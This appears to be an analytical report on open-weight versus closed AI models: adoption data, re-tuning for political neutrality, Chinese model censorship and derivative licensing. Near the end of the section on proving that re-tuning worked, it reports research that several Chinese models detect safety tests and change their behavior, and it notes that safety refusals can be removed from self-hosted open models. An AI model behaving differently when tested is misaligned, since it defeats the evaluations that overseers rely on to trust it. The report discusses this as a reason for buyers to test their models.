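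Some closed models are also cheap. In Databricks' coding test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had the same 89.1% success rate as Claude Opus 5.5 but cost $0.05 per task instead of $1.62. A buyer who only wants to save money may not need open weights. But switching from one closed model to another won't free the buyer from a developer's usage restrictions.

### Why the adoption figures disagree

Databricks, OpenRouter and Vercel run gateways that pass customers' requests to many different models, and all three publish the share of tokens that goes to open models. heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) has a recent figure for Vercel. SlashData, a research firm, worked with Mozilla to survey developers and published the results in *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed business buyers for *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, by Tully,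 Redfern and colleagues (2025).

| Source | Population | Unit | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | Businesses using its gateway | Tokens sent to models that Databricks hosts | 7.3% in July 2026, 30.9% in early November |
| OpenRouter | Developers and companies using its service | Tokens | 31% in early December 2025, 78% in late November 2026 |
| Vercel, as reported by heise online | Applications using its gateway | Tokens | Over 70% in October 2026 |
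| SlashData and Mozilla | 1,494 developers adding AI to applications, May 2026 | People who use any open model | 79% |
| Tully and colleagues | 495 US business decision-makers, November 2025 | Estimated spending | 11% |

Token counts mostly reflect agent use. The average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens in October, about 24 times as many as a request from a person, because agents keep rereading their earlier work. In November, accounts that behaved like agents sent 79% of all tokens but made only 21% of requests. OpenRouter's 78% therefore largely reflects which models run agents and shows much less about which models answer people's questions.

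Closed models still lead in spending, receiving nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open models handled 56% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in August but received only 14% of estimated spending. By those figures, Vercel's customers paid on average about eight times as much per token for closed models. Open models' share of spending there was up from below 4% in June and nearly 9% in July, although DeepSeek's price increase may account for some of August's rise.

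A small number of customers and models can move these totals. Open models' share on Vercel's gateway was 7% in December 2025, according to Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026), and grew to 29% in June. But Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran any open-weight model in production that month. In July a single model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, handled nearly a fifth of all tokens. Vercel found that DeepSeek's gains over Google were concentrated in consumer-facing work such as personal assistants.

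People who sign up for a gateway probably also switch models more readily than most users, since they chose a product that offers many models and some of them are trying models out. The investor Tomasz Tunguz observes that each new release on OpenRouter attracts large-scale testing, followed by a surge in use.

Databricks' customers are closer to the typical large buyer, and its open-weight share is less than half of OpenRouter's. Even that figure may be too high, because Databricks counts only requests to models it hosts and leaves out those that companies send through its gateway to their own OpenAI accounts. The share has also stopped growing for now. It reached about 33% in September and then settled at around 31% while OpenAI was cutting prices, according to a Tunguz analysis cited by Le Monde Informatique. The newspaper warns that the timing does not prove that the price cuts caused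 this.

Databricks also reports that the share of companies that had used only one developer's models fell from 64% in July to 28% in early November. This drop is weaker evidence of switching than it looks, because Databricks counts every provider a company has used since July 20, even one it tried only once. A company that tries a second provider permanently leaves the single-provider group, so the share would tend to fall even if no company moved any regular work.

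An often-cited estimate, published by Tully and colleagues at Menlo on December 9, 2025, puts Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%) at a combined 88% of business use. They call this a share of API usage (access through a developer's programming interface), but a footnote explains that it approximates dollars spent. They asked respondents how they divided their work among models, weighted the answers by the size of each business's AI applications, and checked the results against published financial figures. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which came first, but also in OpenRouter, which benefits when customers switch, so its interests don't all favor closed models.

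Spending figures understate how much cheap models are used. At the price difference on Vercel's gateway, customers who sent half their tokens to open models would spend only 11% of their money on them. Still, open models were probably uncommon in large companies in 2025. Earlier that year, Menlo Ventures (2025) found that open models handled 13% of AI workloads, down from 19% six months before. The main problem with the 88% figure now is its age, because Menlo ran the survey before nearly all of the growth the gateways recorded.

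The 79% in the developer survey has the opposite bias, since someone who tried an open model for one small feature counts as much as someone who runs a whole product on it. Half of the developers used both kinds of model, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. Of those who used open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. These rates imply that about 40% of all the developers ran an open model in production and about 45% ran a closed one, even though more developers used open models overall.

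### Why buyers held back in 2025

Low prices alone did not persuade buyers to switch to open models. Between May and September 2025, open models handled about a fifth of the activity on a platform that Mozilla examined but brought in only about 4% of the revenue, according to Business Standard (2026). If activity means tokens, closed models cost about six times as much per token, yet customers still used them for four-fifths of their work. In mid-2025, only 11% of teams had changed developers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same developer, according to a Menlo survey reported in National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*.

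By late 2026, open models handled most of the tokens on OpenRouter and Vercel, although the price ratio had only moved from about six to about eight. Quality changed more. OpenRouter reports that in January and February 2026 only a few developers had models that worked well as agents, and that open-weight models became good enough over the rest of the year. This fits Cloutier and colleagues' view that R1 was not ready for paid work. Buyers in 2025 may have correctly judged that the cheaper models could not do the job.

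Developers in the Mozilla survey most often cited cost (30%) and privacy (28%) as reasons for choosing open models, according to Business Standard. Vendors say many tasks don't need the best model. Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything makes tools for building apps, told Gillin that "Companies are chartering a jet to cross the street." Dheeraj Pandey of DevRev said his company's tests found almost the same accuracy on business tasks with either kind of model. Both run companies that build products on other developers' models, so they gain if customers accept cheaper ones.

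The remaining obstacles are mostly practical. In Mozilla's results, 27% of developers named the cost of computing or infrastructure as a challenge with open models, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, 24% named maintenance and updates, and 23% named difficulty deploying or hosting them. Only 17% said the models were not good enough, and 12% reported no major challenges. Developers who had given up on open models mentioned cost and compliance about as often as current users did, but they mentioned trouble with operations more often.

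Privacy can count for or against an open model. A hospital that runs one on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to a developer, but it has to secure the system itself. Developers of closed models include security audits, compliance with US health-privacy law and agreements not to keep data with the services they sell.

### Who can credibly switch

Almost any business that uses a gateway or a host can change models. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a model's half-life on Vercel's gateway is now six weeks. Some of that turnover must be customers upgrading to the same developer's latest release, as most teams did in 2025, so it overstates how often they leave a developer, but it does show that their software can handle a change of model. These customers can credibly threaten to switch over price, and over refusals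 if a host offers a model that refuses less. Their threat is weaker when they want a model to meet a demanding standard of neutrality.

Many buyers never choose a model directly. Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made in 2025, up from 53% the year before. A company that buys a customer-service product can threaten to leave the vendor, but only the vendor can threaten to leave OpenAI or Anthropic. The vendor will use that threat to get what it wants, which may be a lower price.

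Large firms with engineers are best able to use open-weight models instead of closed ones. Airbnb relied heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen for customer-facing features in 2025, and the coding company Cursor had built an internal model on it. But size alone doesn't seem to make firms much more likely to run open models in production. Among professional developers who use closed models, the share running them in production rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while among those who use open models it rises only from 53% to 57%.

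SlashData concludes that money and in-house expertise can't be the barrier, because otherwise large firms would do better. That may go too far, since large firms also have stricter security reviews and more old systems to connect, which could cancel out the benefit of having more engineers. Either way, a large firm can't assume that a closed developer will believe its threat to leave. Few companies had tried re-tuning in 2025, when Tully and colleagues described it as a niche technique used mainly by the most advanced teams.

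Organizations that must keep their data on their own machines may have no closed model to choose, so they would use an open one anyway. Their hardware limits which models they can run. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. A hospital with one server therefore has a much weaker alternative than readers of headlines about a 3-point gap might expect.

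The federal agency's position depends on which open models it will accept. Llama was still the most widely used open-weight model in large companies at the end of 2025, but Tully and colleagues noted that it had fallen behind and that Meta had released no major new version since that April. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open, and Chinese developers built seven of them. If the agency rules out Chinese models, it is left with models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index in May, 11 points below Kimi K2.6 and 17 below GPT-5.5. Mozilla reports that a major US developer returned to releasing open-weight models over the summer, so the agency may have a better option now.

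## What a buyer can change by re-tuning a model itself

The bargaining example assumed that the agency's engineers could deliver 70% of the value of neutrality (q = 0.7) and that tuning and hosting would cost 15 (t). Published experiments suggest that q is roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for political balance in English on US topics, and much lower in languages not included in the training. They don't estimate t, but a thousand examples or fewer are often enough, so the training probably costs less than running the model and checking that the change worked.

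### Prompts, filters and reference material

The system prompt is the easiest thing to change, since changing it takes no training data or extra computing. Prompts can push a model toward one side of politics fairly reliably. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), telling models to adopt a right-wing authoritarian persona moved all of them in the intended direction, although some smaller models gave mixed answers on economics when told to adopt a left-libertarian one.

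Getting a model to treat both political sides alike is harder. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Answers about left-wing and right-wing subjects became more alike in tone but less helpful by about the same amount, so the combined score barely changed.

Filters need a program that recognizes unwanted text and staff who decide what counts as unwanted. They can block a slanted answer but can't make it balanced. In tests for *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), GPT-4 refused every harmful question, while Llama answered 30% of them and DeepSeek R1 answered 83%. The paper suggests that filters around GPT-4, a closed model, may explain part of the difference.

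Reference material can change a model's answers without any training. In *Guided Intelligence*, a report from the China Media Project, a research group, Colville, Yang and colleagues put the same questions to two versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The downloadable version, without internet access, gave propaganda-style answers about Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The version on Kimi's website could search the internet and gave balanced answers on both, drawing on sources such as Human Rights Watch. On some other questions, it began to answer from international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal, probably because a filter blocked the answer. Colville and colleagues warn that the answers may become less balanced if a developer connects the model to different sources.

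### Training on examples and comparisons

In supervised tuning, the buyer collects questions, pairs each with the answer it wants, and trains the model to produce similar answers. Preference tuning needs two answers to each question, a better one and a worse one. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), to political summaries. DPO gives each answer y to a question x the score

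r(x, y) = β · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the probability the model in training gives the answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gives it, and β is a constant. Training reduces −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the better answer's score, r₂ is the worse answer's score, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so both scores are zero and this quantity is about 0.69. It falls as the model makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. Someone has to decide which answer in each pair is better, but this method doesn't require a written definition of neutrality.

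Preference tuning isn't always more effective than supervised tuning. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 was asked to write propaganda on 250 subjects, a detector classed 77% of the results as propaganda. The figure fell to 28% after DPO, a form of preference tuning, 14% after supervised tuning, and 10% after a method that combines the two. Two people who checked 50 texts from the combined method rated almost all of them as free of propaganda.

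Phan and colleagues trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. For half of the prompts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro placed each answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between a left-leaning sample and a right-leaning one, and answers in the middle received the highest reward. They multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score so the model couldn't do well by dodging the question. For the other half, they scored only helpfulness.

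They then tested the model on 50 matched pairs of subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The tuned model's score for even tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. That comparison favors the tuned model, because the training and the test used the same list of manipulation techniques. A separate Anthropic test of whether a model helps both political sides equally provides better evidence. The tuned model's score on that test rose from 82% to 98%, while GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%.

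Results are weaker when the training and the test use different languages. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to stop a small Qwen model from agreeing with whatever the user believes. After training in English only, the model still agreed 75.2% of the time in Chinese, down from 97.5%. Agreement fell most on political questions, from 98.4% to 62.3%.

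The table expresses each result as a share of the distance to a perfect score.

| Behavior tested | Model | Before | After | Share of the problem removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even tone toward both sides (Phan and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 61.5% | 51% |
| Helpfulness on political requests (Phan and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | 51.6% | 95.1% | 90% |
| Equal help for both sides, Anthropic's test (Phan and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | 82% | 98% | 89% |
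| Writing propaganda on request (*When Agents Persuade*) | Llama 3.1 | 77% | 10% to 28% | 64% to 87% |
| Agreeing with the user in Chinese after English training (*Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*) | Qwen2.5-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 23% |

If the requirement's value to the agency rises in proportion to that share, q is between about 0.5 and 0.9 in the first four rows. With the other numbers in the bargaining example unchanged, the agency would pay at most 45 for the closed model when q is 0.5 and 37 when q is 0.9. With a q of 0.23, it would pay up to about 50. But value may not be proportional. If a single slanted answer would cause a scandal for the agency, fixing half of the slanted answers gives it much less than half the benefit.

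### Tuning a closed model

Some developers of closed models also sell tuning. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service on 50 to 200 examples at a time, which OpenAI screened. So the agency could re-tune a closed model, but only with data that OpenAI accepts, and it could lose the result if OpenAI retired the version it was built on.

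All the training sets in these experiments passed OpenAI's screening, including some that led the model to make extreme political statements. A customer who tunes a closed model therefore has nearly as much checking to do as one who tunes an open model, and has fewer ways to inspect the model's internals.

### What makes up the cost

Most of these experiments used small models. At two bytes per weight, the 14 billion weights of Qwen3-14B take up 28 gigabytes, which fits on one data-center processor. Phan and colleagues also reduced the work by training a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. DeepSeek R1's 671 billion weights take up about 1.3 terabytes at the same precision, so an agency would need 17 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips just to load it.

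People who can recognize a slanted answer may be harder to find than computers. In two of the experiments, closed models did much of that work. Graham and colleagues used Claude Opus 4 to write most of their training answers. Phan and colleagues used Gemini to score answers and found that a stronger judge produced better results. An agency that copied either design would still rely on a closed developer to prepare its data, though not to run the finished assistant.

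The agency would also have to repeat the work whenever it changed models, and its old training data might not be enough. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), DeepSeek's original R1 used fairly subtle propaganda, while the May 2025 update answered sensitive questions with no subtlety at all. Anyone who had prepared examples to correct the original's framing would have needed to check them all against the update.

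### Removing official content from Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are a hard test of re-tuning because their political content partly reflects government rules. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, AI services in China must register with the internet regulator before public launch, and developers must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services had registered.

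In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four US ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in only 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI had an interest in the outcome, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the announcement to declare that American AI "dominates".

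CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages with a larger set of questions, so the scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. It found that the model agreed on average with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A US agency that answers the public only in English would therefore start with a fairly small problem, and would have less to fix than one that also serves Chinese speakers.

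Later evaluations are less useful for a buyer who cares about political content. In May 2026 CAISI reported on the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards. Neither gives a score for political content, so an agency considering either model would have to measure that itself. Users can remove the safety refusals of open-weight models they run themselves.

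The best-known attempt to remove Chinese censorship from DeepSeek's R1 is R1 1776, which the AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how experts first identified about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then built a program that detects those topics in several languages and used it to find 40,000 user prompts. It collected factual answers to the prompts and trained R1 on them. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that human reviewers and AI judges checked the new model on more than 1,000 examples, and that it did as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning.

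Outside tests soon found that some official Chinese positions remained in the model's answers. The China Media Project tried Perplexity's free version and found more nuanced answers in English but little change in Chinese. Its answer to a question in Chinese about Taiwan still claimed that the island had belonged to China since ancient times. Its answer on Xinjiang praised the Chinese government's human rights record.

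Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found another cause. They built a tool that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss, and ran it on a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. At full precision, the model refused none of the ten groups of politically sensitive topics that they report. After they compressed its weights to 8 bits each, which halves the memory it needs, it refused all ten, including a plain question in English about Tiananmen Square.

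Perplexity had the same problem. One of its engineers confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had tested the full-precision model but was serving the compressed one to customers. Perplexity fixed this by April 8, 2025. The China Media Project ran its tests before then, so it may have tested the compressed model. If so, some of what it found in Chinese came from compression and not from gaps in the training data. Compression doesn't fully explain its results, because the English answers had improved.

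Colville and colleagues found a similar reversion in NurAI, a Malaysian assistant for Muslim users that runs on DeepSeek V3. It gave a balanced answer in English when asked about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", but when they misspelled "its" as "it's", it answered that Taiwan had always been part of China. They tested models from ten companies, including original Chinese models and others built on them, and found official framing in all of them. Their study is qualitative and typically repeats a question three times, so it shows that this framing can come back but not how often.

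A model trained on a censored model's answers doesn't always inherit the censorship. CTGT, a company that builds custom models for businesses, trained a new model on financial reasoning using the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. According to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), the new model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship when CTGT tested it on 152 pairs of prompts. The result covers only one pair of models, and CTGT sells this kind of work. CTGT also trained a different model on DeepSeek's output rather than correcting DeepSeek's own weights.

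*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship can be removed, but not cleanly, which fits these results. A buyer can remove most refusals in the language and form of the model that it trains and tests, but has much less reason to be confident about other languages or forms.

Refusals are also easier to find than slanted answers. Colville and colleagues report that copies of DeepSeek altered to stop refusing still presented subjects the way the Chinese government would, through the facts their answers included. This slant can appear on topics that no list of censored subjects would cover. When researchers asked DeepSeek about Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, its answer included the unprompted claim that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue", according to the think tank CEPA.

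### Changes the buyer didn't ask for

Tuning a model on one subject can shift the political slant of its answers on others. Graham and colleagues wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position, in dry academic language. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then asked each copy about unrelated topics such as criminal justice and the environment. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores further left. On average, answers on other topics moved 0.19 to the right after the right-leaning training and 0.17 to the left after the left-leaning training.

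Ordinary workplace material had nearly the same effect. Graham and colleagues also trained a copy on 50 questions about hiring, performance reviews and conflicts at work, with answers that tended to explain individual problems in terms of wider systems. That copy moved 0.15 to the left. An agency that tuned an assistant on its own personnel guidance could therefore give it a political slant even if the guidance never mentioned politics.

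Even the balanced economics answers moved the model to the right of where it began. Language models typically lean left, as Graham and colleagues note, so a move to the right could bring one closer to the center. But the agency can't tell whether that happened unless it measures the model before and after training.

Some changes were more serious than a shift in tone. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the model trained on left-leaning economics argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. Ordinary ability tests would not have revealed the problem, since scores on a standard mathematics test stayed within one percentage point for every model except one trained on false health claims.

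The effect was smaller on an open-weight model. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the right-leaning training moved answers by 0.04 and the left-leaning training by 0.09. Adding an equal amount of ordinary assistant data also reduced the shifts. The left-leaning shift halved but persisted in all ten topic areas, while the right-leaning shift remained clear in only two. The agency can also easily check for a likely shift before tuning by putting five of its training examples in a prompt. In these experiments, this usually showed the direction of the shift but understated its size and missed some topics altogether.

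Tuning a model for a language or culture can also change its answers on political topics. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compares answers about Russia's war in Ukraine from four variants of Gemma 3 12B and finds that tuning caused systematic drift. All four variants come from the same base model, so other models may behave differently.

### Whether the buyer can prove that it worked

A quiz that places a model on a political map is one of several common but weak forms of proof. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that tuning changed models' scores whether or not the training material was about politics. For one version of Gemma, the change was significant on 75% of tasks with either kind of material. If the agency's assistant moves toward the center of such a map, the training may have made it more balanced or just changed how it answers quizzes.

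Models may also detect when they are being tested. The firm Neo Research found that several Chinese models do this in safety tests and change their behavior, with Kimi K2.6 scoring 60% on its measure of this awareness, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Those tests covered safety, so they don't show that models hide a political slant, but they give the agency a reason to check real conversations as well as test questions.

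A buyer who re-tunes a model must also decide what to test for. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that developers can only approximate neutrality, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their training inherits any tilt in the sample answers that mark the left and right ends of the scale. Their questions cover mainly US and Western politics, in single exchanges. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?*, written for national security organizations, recommends continuous testing, training data chosen by experts, and tests based on the buyer's own scenarios, a combination that few towns or small companies could afford.

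R1 1776 supports the view that most buyers can't verify their own work. Perplexity had AI engineers, human reviewers and a large test set in several languages, yet it still served customers a model that refused questions it had been specifically trained to answer. A school district with two staff members re-tuning a model would be unlikely to do better.

But the same case supports local control. Rager and colleagues could trace the refusals to compression because they could run both versions themselves. Their tool also needs a kind of access that most closed developers, including OpenAI, don't offer. If a closed developer had made Perplexity's mistake, outsiders could have noticed the refusals but would have struggled to find the cause.

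A buyer also needs to test a model it gets through a contract, because if it can't judge its own model's answers, it can't judge a vendor's. A contract is still the better choice for a buyer without the staff to test, since the vendor has probably done some testing and can fix problems that users report. An agency that can test in every language it serves gains more from running its own copy, because a developer's update can't make its test results out of date.

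## How behavior passes from base models to their derivatives

An agency without the staff to re-tune a model can download one that someone else has re-tuned. It then relies on the base model's developer and on whoever made the changes, neither of whom has promised it anything. Large studies of Hugging Face show that licenses tend to loosen and documentation to shrink from one version to the next. In early 2026, Alibaba supplied the base for most new derivatives of the leading open language models. These studies did not test how the models behave, so the evidence on how much behavior carries over is indirect.

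### How a family forms

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the public records of 1.86 million models and linked derivatives to the models they came from. One of the smaller families starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen come directly from IBM's model, of which five are re-tuned and thirteen are compressed. Only two of the eighteen, both re-tuned, have derivatives of their own. Each version has its own page, where its uploader can state a license and add a model card describing it.

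Most chains of derivatives are short, though some run to nearly 40 generations. The study found 191,072 re-tuned models with a recorded parent, and in 40,922 cases (21%) that parent had itself been re-tuned. The other 79% came from a model with no recorded re-tuning. So users usually get a model that only one maker has re-tuned since the base developer released it, although these counts leave out merged and compressed versions.

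Laufer and colleagues also compared the models' metadata, the labels for license, language, task and so on. They gave rare terms more weight and scored each pair of models from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions). Pairs from the same family scored higher than random pairs, but two models re-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes to the labels would have made the siblings less alike, so the makers must be making many of the same changes. Similar metadata is weak evidence of similar behavior, because two siblings with identical labels could still answer a question about gun control differently.

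### Licenses loosen and documentation shrinks

In about 15% of the study's 320,065 parent-child pairs, or some 48,000, the two models had different licenses. Most of these changes were from licenses with restrictions to licenses without them. Google's Gemma license, for example, bars uses such as sexual chatbots and requires anyone who passes on a Gemma model or a derivative to include the agreement. When a derivative of a Gemma-licensed model has a different license, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms.

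Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licenses in a single order that fits 84% of the license changes. Probably less than 84% of the changes were to a looser license, since some steps in the order lead from one permissive license to another.

Labeling a derivative of a Google model "MIT" probably doesn't cancel Google's terms, and according to the study, some of these license changes may violate the original license. An agency that trusts the label could break a usage restriction it never saw.

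About half of models have no stated license, according to the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that such models accounted for 31% of downloads in 2025. The lower figure suggests that popular models are more likely to have a stated license.

Derivatives also come with less documentation. When a model and its derivative both have model cards, the derivative's is on average about half as long, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". OMB has agencies ask vendors for a model, system or data card, but a vendor offering a typical derivative might have only a short, machine-written one.

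The base models' documentation has also become less informative. Longpre and colleagues found that 79% of downloads in 2022 went to models whose training data was disclosed and available, but by 2025 about 40% did.

Derivatives also list fewer languages than their parents, usually only English. A model labeled only for English can still answer in Chinese. If its maker trained and tested it only in English, its Chinese answers may still be close to the base model's, as happened in some of the re-tuning experiments.

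### Whose models people build on

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records of 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. To measure trends, they counted only downloads of models less than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading older ones. In some analyses, they credited a derivative's downloads to the developer of its base model.

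Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell as thousands of hobbyists adapted image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Concentration started to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen took 14% of recent downloads between them.

Those figures cover every kind of model. For language models alone, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and the derivatives that name one of them as a base. It left out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies converted only to run on personal computers. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%.

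Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share and adding up the results. The total is 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two equal suppliers. The shares Lambert and Brand report for February 2026 give a total of about 0.5, which may be unusually high because Alibaba released a new Qwen series that month. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share since May 2025 at 40% or more. At 40%, the total would be about 0.2, the same as for five equal suppliers.

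Counts of Qwen's whole family vary by source. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged with Qwen's name. In August it counted 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, in a report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba put the total at more than 300,000 that same month, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of November, Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026). That total is less than 6% of the 3 million public models on the platform, many of which generate images, classify text or name no base model.

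A derivative and its base model can come from different countries. Most of the US open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of the August report. Many were compressed or converted for particular chips, so their makers may not have tried to change the models' responses.

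### Downloads and derivatives are not use

A study by Longpre and colleagues found that 49.6% of downloads went to 2,875 models, counting every model that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in any week over five years. Hugging Face, whose report shares four authors with the study, wrote in March that 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. This is probably a misreading that makes downloads look more concentrated than they are. The Open Source Initiative repeated Hugging Face's figure when it argued that developers' decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on their models.

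Many popular models also produce no political opinions or refusals that they could pass on. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers for search. People and programs downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months. In a sample that Friedman analyzed in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, text-generating models received only 17.6% of downloads.

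Download totals also depend on how downloads are counted. Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026 by mid-August, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). That is nearly as many as Longpre and colleagues counted for all models over five years. Growth explains some of this, but Longpre and colleagues also counted each user only once a day, whereas Lambert and Brand note that the public figures include every request for a model's files. In the public figures, an automated test that fetches a model every hour adds 24 downloads a day, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one.

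Derivative counts have a similar problem, because people can adapt a model that few others use. Meta's models were still the base for about a tenth of new derivatives in early 2026, when none of them was among the ten most used open models on OpenRouter. A company can also build a widely used product on an open-weight model without uploading anything, so the product doesn't appear in the base model's count.

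### Cursor's coding model and its Kimi base

Cursor, which sells a programming tool, launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026. The launch materials presented the model as Cursor's own and named no outside base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. A developer then found an internal identifier in Cursor's service that referred to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, as Particle.news reported in *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor confirmed the connection, and co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the launch post should have named Kimi, according to eWeek.

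The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains why Cursor chose it. Cursor compared candidates on programming knowledge, ability to track a program's state, efficiency, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It selected Kimi K2.5 for its coding ability, but Composer 2 also inherited the model's other behaviors.

Cursor then trained the model on a large body of text, mostly code, and afterwards on realistic programming tasks, scoring each attempt. Most of the score was for solving the problem, but Cursor also rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and penalized faults such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It watched for new bad habits during training, such as leaving long trains of thought in code comments, and added rewards to correct them when needed. It also penalized each answer for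 the time it took, with the penalty rising quickly at first and then more gradually, so the model would be brief on easy requests and still think at length about hard ones.

Cursor could impose these behavioral requirements without asking Moonshot. They cover what a programmer would notice. If a user asked Composer 2 about Taiwan, the answer might still be largely Kimi's, because rewards for tidy code don't depend on how the model answers such questions.

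Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Those shares don't measure how much of the model's behavior comes from each source. Training on about a thousand well-chosen prompts can make a model much more even-handed about politics, while a vast amount of training on code might not change how it handles political topics.

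A term in Kimi K2.5's license might have let customers know what they were buying. It requires large commercial products to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently, according to BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*. BestHub also reports that Moonshot employees publicly questioned whether Cursor had complied. Moonshot's official account then posted a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), congratulating Cursor and saying that Cursor was using the model through a host, Fireworks, under an "authorized commercial partnership". If the partnership replaced the public license, a private agreement removed a requirement that would have informed customers.

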